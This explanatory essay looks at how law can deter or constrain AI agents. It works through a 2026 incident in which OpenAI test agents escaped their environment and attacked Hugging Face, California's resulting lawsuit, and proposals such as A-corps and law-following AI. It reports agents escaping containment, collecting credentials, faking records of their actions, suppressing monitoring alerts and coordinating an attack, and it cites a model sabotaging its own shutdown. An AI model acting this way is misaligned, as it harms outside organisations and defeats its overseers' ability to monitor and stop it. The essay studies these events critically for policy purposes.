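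After the attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit brought its own suit in a California court. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* dates his subpoena to later that month, but other coverage dates it to October.

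California Attorney General Bonta filed the state's suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In his announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the complaint's two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is public nuisance, which in California means a harm affecting a community or a considerable number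 of people. The state argues that unsafe testing's potential harm outweighs its social value.

Bonta also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 incidents, not all of which were necessarily successful attacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The state accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

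OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other laboratories do have related problems. According to The Vanguard USA, the AI company Cohere claimed that a model from Alibaba tried to send a file to an outside server during an isolated test. But even if other laboratories share the problem, it may still be one that OpenAI should have guarded against.

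No court has ruled on either claim. The latest news article on the case, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on the Sunday after the filing.

### What $2,500 per violation could amount to

California is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves at trial. For one defendant, then,

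penalty = $2,500 × number of violations.

The result depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation.

| If one violation is | Number | Penalty for each defendant | Total for the two named defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| An action recovered by Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

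These counts are illustrative, because the court has not decided what one violation is. The state would also have to prove that each counted act broke the law. The first row covers every alleged loss of control, and the other two cover a single attack. None of the rows covers the claim that OpenAI misled the public. If the court treated each person misled by a statement as a separate violation, and the state proved a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

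At the violation counts in the table, the penalty looks small compared with the money in the industry. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Even $88 million is about 0.05 per cent of that half. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in their six days at OpenAI, as much as both defendants together would pay for 80 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. That could be a much larger sum, but it would be hard to calculate because the agents were only being tested.

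The choice of unit also determines what the penalty discourages. If an incident is one violation, each defendant pays $2,500 whether one agent attacks or 700 do. If each action is a violation, the company has a reason to stop an attack quickly. Hugging Face recovered roughly 4,000 actions a day, so each extra day would add about $10 million per defendant.

Becker's detection gap appears here too. If the state could prove only the 27 incidents that OpenAI had made public, the penalty for each defendant, counted by incident, would fall from $200,000 to $67,500. A company can therefore lower its expected penalty by keeping incidents private, unless investigators can obtain its records. Bonta has had to fight for a list of incidents, whereas banks routinely report their deposits.

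### What an injunction adds

Bonta wants an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, that would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Unlike the civil penalty, an injunction doesn't depend on the number of violations, and it also applies to future conduct. In Cooter's terms, a fixed penalty per violation is close to a price, which a wealthy company might pay while carrying on as before, whereas a company that crosses the line set by an injunction can be held in contempt of court.

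How useful that edge is depends on how precisely the judge draws it. OpenAI had tested the environment that the agents escaped from and believed it was secure, so an order to use "adequate" safeguards might only require the company to repeat what it thought it had already done. The state's own evidence suggests a more specific order. According to the complaint, an agent escaped from another training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

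A judge could require software to halt a run as soon as a serious alert appears. This would put a built-in limit between the agent and the outside world, as the Market Access Rule does for brokers. A court could later examine the company's records. OpenAI already has a slower process, in which staff who receive a severe alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average rate of the July attack, agents would take about 90 actions in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

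An injunction in this case would bind only OpenAI, whereas the Market Access Rule applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange, so no broker gains an advantage by leaving out the checks. If only one AI company has to delay its tests, its competitors may not delay theirs, and the company will have a reason to seek the weakest order it can get. This partly supports Pusateri's complaint about being singled out, although it is better as an argument for a general rule than as a defence to the suit.

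### Copies that fail together

The number of agents makes this different from a break-in by one faulty program. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 instances of a model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking another company on any given day. If the instances fail independently, about ten will attack each day, and there will almost never be more than 30. If they all fail for the same reason, there may be no attacks for 99 days and then 1,000 on the hundredth.

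In both cases, an average of ten agents attack each day, so the expected penalty at $2,500 per attacking agent is $25,000 a day. A risk-neutral company would therefore have no extra reason to prevent the simultaneous failure. But the harm may be far greater when the agents act together, because people have to respond to all of them at once and the agents can help one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

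The July agents clearly did not fail independently. Of the 533 active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. Two causes probably contributed. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal model, which would tend to have the same dispositions. The summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to the more widely released GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also influenced one another through their messages, as with the one that waited for "GO".

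There is some evidence that the shared dispositions mattered even without the messages. OpenAI's repairs in early July had erased an earlier message board, and agents in the new test soon created two more, about five hours apart. Separating agents more thoroughly should make it harder for an attack to spread, but copies of the same model may still look for the same way out.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The agents that found the board had usually been given impossible tasks and had done an unusually large amount of reasoning on them, so the figure of 90 per cent does not mean that nine in ten copies of the model would attack a company. Some agents refused, which shows that copies can behave differently in similar situations.

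Shared errors can affect monitoring as well. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, University of Amsterdam researcher Törnberg (2026) points out that agents which seem independent may share an underlying model and its systematic mistakes, so agreement among them may provide little independent evidence. If a company uses 100 copies of one model to watch 1,000 others, a trick that one copy misses may get past all 100. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to search transcripts that included its own, and they found cases of tampering that it had missed. They attribute this mainly to the complexity of the tampering, so it isn't clear that a different model would have done better.

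### Why the state sued the company

An AI agent is not a legal person, so California could not have sued one. Some scholars propose sanctioning AI agents directly, but even a court with that power would have had difficulty here. The agents chose their own names, and the one that started the message board handed its work to another with the same task and a similar name. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, so none of these coordinators was still running when Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days later.

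Törnberg argues that human institutions often rely on persistent identities, reputations and reciprocity. A scientist reviews other people's papers partly because colleagues will remember whether she did her share. A trader who cheats may find that nobody will deal with him again. But an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent, or run it under a new identity, which makes obligations and sanctions harder to enforce. He concludes that identifiable people or organisations must be accountable, with records of what their agents did and which models they used.

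His seven principles for AI institutions are proposals based on theories about people, and he recommends testing them by placing matched groups of agents under different rules. The July incident both supports and complicates his point about identity. The agents developed their own working rules, with messages such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP", and often obeyed them. When one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy a dataset, they waited. So agents with temporary identities can respond to authority without the threat of punishment. The danger is that they may follow another agent's instructions as readily as those of the people in charge.

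Suing OpenAI avoids having to trace each agent. The company has assets and a lasting identity, and it chose the models, the test and the safeguards. Bonta compared AI systems with cars and toys, whose makers must not test dangerous designs without proper precautions, according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*. The comparison fits the decision to run the test better than it fits what followed, because the models searched for a way out of the test, which a car would not do.

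### Whether pressure on OpenAI reaches the agents

Bonta filed the suit four months after the July attack, so, as with the delay in the Knight Capital case, it came too late to influence the agents' actions in the attack. A penalty on OpenAI also takes nothing from an agent that is trying to pass a test. It can affect what the agent does next only if people at OpenAI respond by changing the model, its instructions or the systems around it.

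After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. These are OpenAI's own measurements on one kind of task, but they suggest that a company can reduce the danger quickly without retraining a model. OpenAI had not applied any of this protection to the agents in the July test.

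OpenAI has also begun to change its training, aiming to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely or asking for help. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, giving GPT-5 a similar option sharply reduced its cheating. Other training is supposed to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. A legal penalty could change an agent's dispositions in this way, but only after engineers had turned a court's general demand for safety into specific rewards, and only as far as the agent learned the intended lesson.

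The company made many of these changes before California sued. It had isolated the internal model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. It is hard to say how much the threat of a lawsuit contributed, because public attention and the company's own alarm must have played a part, and Bonta's investigation did not formally open until September. The changes were incomplete. Besides the escape on 20 September, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

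Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. The company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. A defender that can close a connection doesn't have to know who owns the agents or what their goals are. But most potential victims have less skill with AI than Hugging Face, and Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

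### What the incident leaves open about power penalties

As far as is known, nobody has tested a power penalty on these agents, so the attack cannot show that such a penalty fails or that one would have prevented it. It can only show some of the conditions under which a penalty would have to work.

The agents acquired power in the sense used for AUP. OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). A power penalty is meant to discourage this kind of behaviour.

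But the agents responded to their beliefs about how they would be scored, including a belief in a check that did not exist. A power penalty added to the test's scoring program would have affected them only if they had known about it, and they might then have tried to get around it too. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, but an agent could easily distort a penalty calculated from such records.

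A penalty during training might have had more effect. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed its systems for ways to cheat, and that training reinforced this. Penalising the access they gained might have weakened the habit before the test began. But someone would have had to notice and measure it at the time, and OpenAI identified the trend only when it looked back with improved monitors.

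Some agents also thought they had nothing left to lose, because they had seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the scoring program to disqualify them. Other agents therefore urged them to sacrifice their runs for the group. A penalty can't deter an agent that already expects a score of zero if its score can't go any lower. Courts have the same problem when they fine someone who has no money.

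AUP would also face the problem Armstrong found with helpers, since one agent in the group could do nothing while others broke into a server for it. Armstrong's agent had to build its helper first, while these agents found hundreds already running.

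## Punishing AI agents or building them to obey the law

Courts punish people by taking away things they already value. A fine takes a thief's money, prison takes his freedom, and a conviction may drive away his friends. An AI agent has no body to lock up and usually owns nothing, which is one reason California sued OpenAI and not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Legal scholars have suggested either giving AI agents something to lose or building agents that refuse to break the law even when they would lose nothing by breaking it.

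### Why fines and detention may not reach an AI agent

The law of agency governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and company directors. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks how much of it would work for AI agents. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website within a few months. A human manager with that job would have a salary, a reputation and perhaps a licence to protect. Each of the usual sanctions is difficult to use on an AI agent.

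| Sanction | What a person stands to lose | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Income and position | Stopping the agent may be very costly, or the agent may resist |
| Fine | Money | The agent does not value money by default |
| Prison | Freedom | The agent does not value freedom by default |
| Public disgrace | Trust and standing | The agent may be indifferent to its reputation |

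Kolt takes his explanation from the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". On their account, a legal penalty deters a machine only if somebody has programmed the machine to include the penalty in its calculations.

A designer could try to make the agent care about money or freedom, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent that wants money has a reason to divert some of the shop's profits to itself. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom he cites, points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. An agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off, and switching it off is one of the main ways to stop it doing harm. Some researchers expect that resistance to appear even if nobody designs it.

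Fines worked on the AI sellers studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose prompt had made profit their goal. But fines do little about incompetence. Kolt gives the example of a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy because a question is unfamiliar. A person might study harder under threat of dismissal, but a threat won't help an agent that lacks the ability to answer correctly.

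One reply is that companies don't have feelings either, and the law regularly fines them. Lawrence Solum made this comparison in an early article on legal personhood for AI, published in 1992. Fines work on companies because the people who run them care about the company's money. Whether fines could work on AI agents in the same way may therefore depend on whether the agents could run something whose money mattered to them.

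### Deciding which AI did it

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes such an entity, but it begins with the problem of whom to punish. Its example is a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the connection.

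The paper separates two questions an investigator would have to answer. One is which human can answer for each of an AI's actions, a link the paper calls *thin identity*. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Establishing this link is harder than it sounds, because even a careful user is safer from lawsuits if nobody can trace his agents to him, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

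*Thick identity* divides AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals, so that a penalty applies to the unit that made the decision. Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans liable can't replace this. If a supermarket employee attacks a customer for private reasons, fining the supermarket may lead it to screen its staff better, but only the employee knows what he is planning, and he can prevent the attack simply by not carrying it out. Similarly, a user who checked every decision an AI agent made would lose most of the benefit of using it.

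A story about twins shows why the law has to identify agents by their goals. Whenever Betty misbehaves, people blame her identical twin, Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. But if the twins want the same thing and neither minds which of them gets it, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

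Deleting one copy of a model hardly punishes it if all copies share one goal, but if each copy's goal is to complete the task itself, deletion defeats that goal. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true of a given AI system. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held the only copy and that the model would never run again. This suggests that the existence of other copies affects how some models respond to shutdown, though a change of wording can affect a model's behaviour for other reasons too.

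### A company that AI agents run

The proposed solution is the *A-corp* (algorithmic corporation), a legal person that identifiable humans own and AI agents run. The agents have no separate legal existence.

An A-corp acts through a secret digital key, whereas an ordinary company acts through employees whom a court can name. When the owners set up the A-corp, they give the key to one or more managing agents, which can issue narrower permissions to others. In the household example, one copy might be allowed to inspect the network settings, while another could make purchases of up to $100. A bank or shop would check the permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second. An investigator could later trace each act through the chain of permissions to the A-corp and its owners, without deciding how many AI agents there had been. The A-corp could not claim in its defence that an agent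 had exceeded its instructions, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

This arrangement provides thin identity fairly directly. The owners could lose whatever they had invested, and existing doctrines would let a court pursue their other assets in some cases, such as fraud or underfunding the company. Thick identity also depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, the claim that an agent needs resources whatever its goal, and above all computing power to run. A fine can therefore affect an agent that doesn't care about money. If a court takes $50,000 from an A-corp that manages a warehouse, the agents running it can buy less stock and computing time, and are less likely to reach their goal.

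Two processes are supposed to turn each A-corp into a unit that the law can usefully punish. The first is incentives. Suppose one agent holds the key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy of the same model has been told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first agent gives the second full control, the second may spend the money on the flight to Copenhagen, and no court will help because the A-corp authorised the purchase. So the first agent might start by letting the second book a car to the airport, and extend its permissions only if it proves reliable.

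Market selection deals with the remaining mistakes. An A-corp whose managers have conflicting goals will waste its assets, lose business to better-run rivals and eventually be unable to pay for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to have coherent goals, and to take precautions against causing harm because paying damages would hinder those goals.

Under the A-corps proposal, adoption would begin as voluntary, but the law would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they deal with the public. This is because some people can't check an agent's credentials, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others would rather not, such as a buyer of illegal goods. Businesses would have to verify the agents they deal with, and might share liability if they failed to.

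### Where the A-corp might fail

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that they treat machines as if machines had fears and desires. They reply that incentives can work on any agent that changes course when an action becomes more expensive, whether or not it feels anything when it loses money. This seems right for agents that plan well enough to foresee how a lawsuit next year would affect what they can do afterwards.

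The second objection is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. An A-corp might make this easier by giving the AI a legal way to build up resources. The reply is that a misaligned agent would seek resources anyway, and a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp holds. A legal route to resources also makes crime less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have a reason to help defend it. But confiscation has to happen before the turn, and a court may be less able to take resources by force the longer an agent has spent accumulating them.

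The resource constraint also assumes that agents have to buy what they need. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent that copied itself to a secret location would struggle to rent computing power, because sellers would have legal protection only when dealing with an A-corp. That would hinder an agent that pays, but one that stole computing power would bypass the registry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran code on the company's servers without a contract.

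Coherence inside each A-corp also doesn't settle whether two A-corps are separate agents. Suppose two A-corps with different owners use copies of one model and, as in the second version of the twins, the copies share a goal without caring which of them achieves it. One A-corp could take on the dangerous work with very little money while the other held the savings, so the pair would lose almost nothing if the first went bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage agents from multiplying A-corps. Counting all of one owner's A-corps together, as banking law does with affiliates, would miss a pair with separate owners.

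Even with a single A-corp, a fine can take no more than the A-corp has. Suppose an illegal act would advance the agents' goal as much as $40,000 would, and the agents use up this gain before the case ends. The victim's damages would be $200,000, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent.

| The A-corp's assets | Expected loss | Does the illegal act pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
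| $80,000 | $40,000 | Break-even |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | No |
| $2 million | $100,000 | No |

An A-corp with less than $80,000 has too little to lose for a fine to deter it. This threshold is the gain divided by the probability of detection, as in Becker's calculation, except that the legislator can no longer make up for poor detection by raising the fine.

Deterring an agent with the threat of confiscation conflicts with the purpose of a power cap, because the agent must hold assets before it can lose them, and assets are a form of power. The conflict is mild in the example, where a regulator could cap assets at $200,000 because anything above that adds nothing to deterrence. But the required assets rise with the gain from breaking the law, so the agents that most need deterring would have to be rich already. If an illegal act would give an agent control of something worth $1 billion to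 it, the agent would need $2 billion in assets, at the same rate of detection, for the threat to deter it.

A deposit with a third party might help, since the agents could forfeit the money but could not spend it in the meantime. But like Bostrom's reward tokens, the deposit would deter only agents that expected to get it back and had a use for the money. An internal power penalty that works as intended makes the conflict worse, because an agent that tries less to gain resources may also mind losing them less.

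The remaining objection is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits of automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. Voters could also keep them out of critical industries or limit each one's size according to its record of trustworthiness. The size limit would be an external cap, and a registry would make an A-corp's property easier to measure than most kinds of power. But the cap would help only if voters kept enough power to impose it, which they might not if A-corps owned much of the economy.

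### Duties without rights

The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would not need property. They want the law to treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", attributing its actions to the agent itself and imposing duties on it. The agent would not have to be a legal person, because the law can assign rights and duties separately. Young children, for example, have many legal rights but few duties. An AI agent could have duties without any rights, if it can work out what the law requires and adjust its behaviour.

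O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent can have a duty to obey the law even if it is a tool. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The people behind the agent would still have a duty of their own to make sure that it followed the law.

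Many offences require intent, and critics say that a machine can't intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a disposition to do what advances a goal and avoid what frustrates it, and that an AI agent may well have such a disposition. They also think that courts can use whichever test of an agent's "mental state" best protects people, without settling whether machines really have intentions.

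Older proposals for machines that obey the law usually had programmers translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments, follow changes in the law and consult a lawyer about hard cases. An agent that understood why a payment limit existed could refuse to split a large transfer into small ones. In this respect it would resemble the judges in *Gregory v. Helvering* more than a penalty formula. But the agent interprets the rule that restrains it, and if it has a strong interest in one reading, it may find that reading convincing.

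The proposal gives priority to central parts of constitutional law, criminal law and the basic law of torts, rather than requiring an agent to obey every law, and it leaves room for some legal risk. It also compares the law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever this serves the user. A henchman avoids crimes that would probably lead to a lawsuit against its user, but only because of what could happen to the user.

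O'Keefe and colleagues consider government the most urgent case because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. An AI henchman working for an official may therefore predict that carrying out an illegal order poses almost no risk to the official. A human civil servant given the same order might still refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution.

Enforcement would fall on the people who build, own, deploy or use such agents, who could face fines or claims for damages after a violation. In high-stakes settings, especially government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law, much as a bank needs approval before a merger. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems. Without some rules like these, they expect a market for henchmen, because an agent that will break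 the law for its user is sometimes worth more to that user.

The demonstration would be difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, an early-2025 model, which refused between 85 and 99 per cent of the requests it should have refused and complied with only 71 to 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Those tests used the company's own content rules, and later models may do better. They still show that an agency granting permits would have to weigh wrongful compliance against wrongful refusal. It would also have to consider repeated attempts. If an agent wrongly agrees once in a hundred attempts and a user rephrases an illegal request a thousand times, about ten attempts should succeed, unless something stops the user earlier.

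### Holmes's bad man and Hart's internal point of view

Two older ideas from legal philosophy, both of which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, help separate fear of a sanction from acceptance of a rule. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know what the law is to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man has no interest in morality. He predicts what the courts will do to him and obeys when the prediction is unpleasant enough. Becker's offender reasons this way, and so does the henchman, except that it makes the prediction on someone else's behalf.

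The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought this picture left out most of what makes a legal system work. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguished between external and internal points of view on rules. Someone who takes the external view sees only a pattern of behaviour and likely punishment. A driver who takes the internal view treats a red light as a reason to stop, criticises other drivers who run it, and accepts criticism if he runs it himself. He need not think the rule morally good, and may follow it out of habit or because everybody else does.

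Arbel and colleagues claim that the A-corp would generally obey the law even if all the agents inside it were like Holmes's "bad man" and cared nothing for lawfulness. Law-following AI requires an agent to behave more as if it held Hart's internal point of view. The agent needs no sense of obligation, but the illegality of an act must count against doing it, whatever the chance of being caught.

The two kinds of agent behave differently when detection becomes less likely. With a gain of 100 and a fine of 300, both obey at a detection probability of 0.5. If the bad man discovers that nobody reads the logs at weekends, so that the probability falls to 0.1, it breaks the law then, while the law-following agent still obeys. A more capable agent will be better at finding such gaps and at creating them, for example by deleting a record, so sanctions deter it less even if the law and policing stay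 the same.

Before deployment, the two agents may be impossible to tell apart. An examiner could give each a chance to commit a crime that appears undetectable, but a capable bad man might suspect a test and refuse. Such suspicion is realistic, since the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face spent days preparing for a check that did not exist. Training has the same difficulty, because rewarding an agent for obeying the law under observation may teach it to obey the law or only to obey when it might be caught.

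Some of those agents refused to take part in the attack, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. An agent that accepted a rule would behave roughly this way, but nobody knows what produced the behavior. Hart argued that sanctions are still necessary when people accept rules, because sanctions protect those who obey willingly from being exploited by those who would not. Developers of law-following agents would need the same protection, because competitors selling henchmen could otherwise take their customers.

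### When lawful conduct still does harm

An agent that obeys every law can still cause damage. Kolt imagines an agent running an online business for one person. While serving that person faithfully, it might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy products that badly harm the environment, and it could often do so legally.

Speed and scale make this gap wider, because legislators often rely on the effort an act takes to limit how often people do it. Suppose anyone may object to a planning application, and writing an objection takes a resident an evening. A developer could run 10,000 instances of a model, each filing 20 objections a day against rivals' projects. The planning office would receive 200,000 objections a day, and every one might be truthful and in the proper form. A legislature could limit the number from each person, but only after noticing the problem, and the office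 could not function until it did.

An agent can also gain power lawfully. A law-following agent would respect the ten per cent deposit limit when buying a bank, but it could still win deposits from rivals, or learn to keep prices high without making an agreement that competition law forbids. A power penalty covers some of these gains because it applies to measured increases in power whether or not they are legal.

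O'Keefe and colleagues still have a good reason for tying agents to the law. In a democracy, elected representatives make the law, so it has a better claim to obedience than values a company has chosen. Relying on lawmakers is also the proposal's main weakness. If a government changes the law so that it can imprison its opponents, an agent that follows only the law has no ground for refusing to help.

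### Law or shared values

Hanson made a more general case for law in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog essay. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for one where they could prosper and others would not rob or attack them, and would care much less how its inhabitants answered surveys about their values. He thought people should choose future robots the same way. While robots are about as capable as humans, they should be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, humans would be like retirees, who can live comfortably as long as younger people respect their property.

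Hanson allowed that people might worry about newcomers who could vote to overturn the law or who were unhappy enough to revolt. Both concerns matter more for AI systems than for most immigrants, because a developer can start a million copies in an afternoon.

Hanson's comparison with retirement depends on the strong needing the same law as the weak. Retired people are safe partly because the young expect to grow old, and partly because a court that let someone seize a pensioner's house would make every owner nervous. AI agents might keep the peace among themselves under rules that left humans out. Many colonial societies protected settlers' property while taking land from the people who already lived there. Arbel and colleagues rely on a similar hope when they expect A-corps to defend the legal order against a rogue member. Their design gives that hope some support, because A-corps would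 have human owners and use the same courts, but A-corps could defend a legal order that no longer served people.

Hart's distinction also suggests that law and values are harder to separate than Hanson's title implies. Robots that obey only as bad men will behave well only as long as somebody can catch and punish them, which is least certain once they are far more capable than humans. If they instead accept the law, respect for law is one of their values, and a designer has to instil it with the same unreliable methods as any other value. Hanson's argument still narrows the task, because a designer who only needs agents to respect a shared law can leave many disputes about values unsettled.

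### Refusing to help someone take power

Anthropic has tried to give its Claude models values that go further than the law. In January 2026 it published a constitution that describes the character and conduct it wants the models to have, and it uses this document in training. One of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions is on helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the economy or the military. Claude should also refuse to help with smaller illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks.

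Historically, people who wanted to take or keep power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed. AI agents could remove this check by doing the work instead. Anthropic therefore wants each Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such an attempt requires, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

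The constitution directs Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy. Claude is supposed to support checks and balances even when no law requires them. This approach addresses the problem of a government that legalises its own abuses, which building AI to follow the law does not. It also relies more on the model's judgment, because people disagree about legitimacy more often than about whether a statute forbids something.

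The constitution and AUP target different holders of power. An agent could help a general take over a country without becoming any more able to pursue its own auxiliary goals, and AUP would then apply no penalty. A refusal to assist covers that case if the agent recognises what the general is doing. But he may divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, such as a transport schedule and a list of addresses, and give each to a different instance.

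The comparison with soldiers is also weak because copies of one model decide less independently than people do. Suppose a takeover needs 100 people to cooperate, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, and they all respond alike, the chance is 95 per cent. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real soldiers influence one another, a coup can survive some refusals, and copies of a model don't always respond alike. But the check that soldiers provided relied on many people making separate moral decisions. With a single model, most of the protection depends on whether training succeeded once, and a person who finds one argument that persuades the model can use it on every copy.

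The constitution also covers only models that Anthropic trains to follow it. A leader who wanted obedient agents could download a model from a developer with no such policy. O'Keefe and colleagues would require a government to get approval before it deploys an agent. That requirement is meant for this situation, but a leader who already controlled the approving agency could have it approve the agent.
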